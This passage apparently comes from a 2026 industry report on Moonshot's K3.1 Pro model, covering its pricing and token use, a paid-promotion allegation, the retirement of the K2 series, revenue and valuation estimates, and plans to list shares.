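Moonshot's Chinese rivals may be slow to respond. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but that American limits on computing power could delay it until 2027. The site also reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts new models into three tiers by comparing them with the best open and closed systems. Models in the first tier qualify for public release under certain conditions, so DeepSeek may keep some stronger models closed.

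### The allegation of paid promotion

The day after the launch, Franzen also reported an alleged scandal on X about paid influencers and K3.1 Pro, linking to a post by a user called elshayib_. If influencers were paid to praise the model, their posts would be poor evidence of its quality. The allegation does not directly affect the scores from Artificial Analysis, which ran its own tests.

### Prices and the end of K2

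K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens ($0.20 if cached) and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. The programming session that would have cost $14.40 with K3 costs $9.60 with K3.1 Pro if it uses the same number of tokens. A faster version, Highspeed, generates text two to three times as quickly for twice the price, except that cached input costs the same.

K3.1 Pro uses more tokens than K3. It cost $2.11 per task on version 4.3.2 of the Index, according to Artificial Analysis, slightly more than K3's $2.00. Because its token prices are lower, that implies almost 60% more tokens per task. High token use also caused many of the quota complaints in October, when one developer sent only a greeting and saw 42,000 tokens counted, according to 钛媒体.

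Moonshot's price advantage over American companies had also shrunk. In July, K3's list prices were 40% to 50% below those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol scores nine points higher on version 5 of the Index. K3.1 Pro is still half the price of Opus 5.5, and customers can run K3.1 Pro themselves, which they cannot do with Sol.

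Moonshot was meanwhile withdrawing its cheaper K2 series. It closed the series to new API customers on 31 October and planned to retire it by the end of December, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Customers who move from K2.6 to K3.1 Pro will pay about twice as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token. The K2 weights remain available, so customers can instead run the old model through another host or on their own machines.

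### Revenue, valuation and plans to list

Sacra estimates that Moonshot's annualised revenue grew from $300 million in June to $1 billion in August, after K3 came out. Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion. August followed an exceptionally successful launch, so actual revenue for 2026 will be well below $1 billion unless growth continued strongly.

Moonshot earns money from subscriptions and API use. In October its international plans cost $19, $39, $99 and $199 a month, according to Sacra, and the more expensive ones allow more use and more agents at once. The lower API prices make the $2 billion target harder to reach. If all of Moonshot's revenue came from the API, the company would have to sell three times as many tokens to double its revenue at the new prices. In late October it did not have enough hardware to serve its existing subscribers at busy times.

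Sacra puts Moonshot's 2026 valuation at $50 billion, up from the $30 billion the company was seeking in June. The $50 billion figure is about 50 times Moonshot's annualised August revenue. The ratio was about 100 in June, so revenue had grown faster than the valuation.

Demand for the shares was strong enough to attract fraudsters. On 14 August Moonshot's legal department warned that people were pretending to raise money for the company and said it had reported them to the police. It denied that any "friends' fund" or special channel for investors existed, according to 观察者网's *月之暗面严正声明* (2026). The company name in the notice is that of a joint-stock company, the legal form a mainland Chinese company needs before it can list its shares.

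By October Moonshot was planning to go public. ChinaTechNews linked to a report on the Indian news site Mint that Moonshot executives were in talks to settle a dispute with a shareholder before the listing. This may be the long-running dispute with investors in Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI, which Caixin Global had described in September as still under negotiation. Companies usually try to settle such claims before listing because new investors need to know who owns the existing shares.
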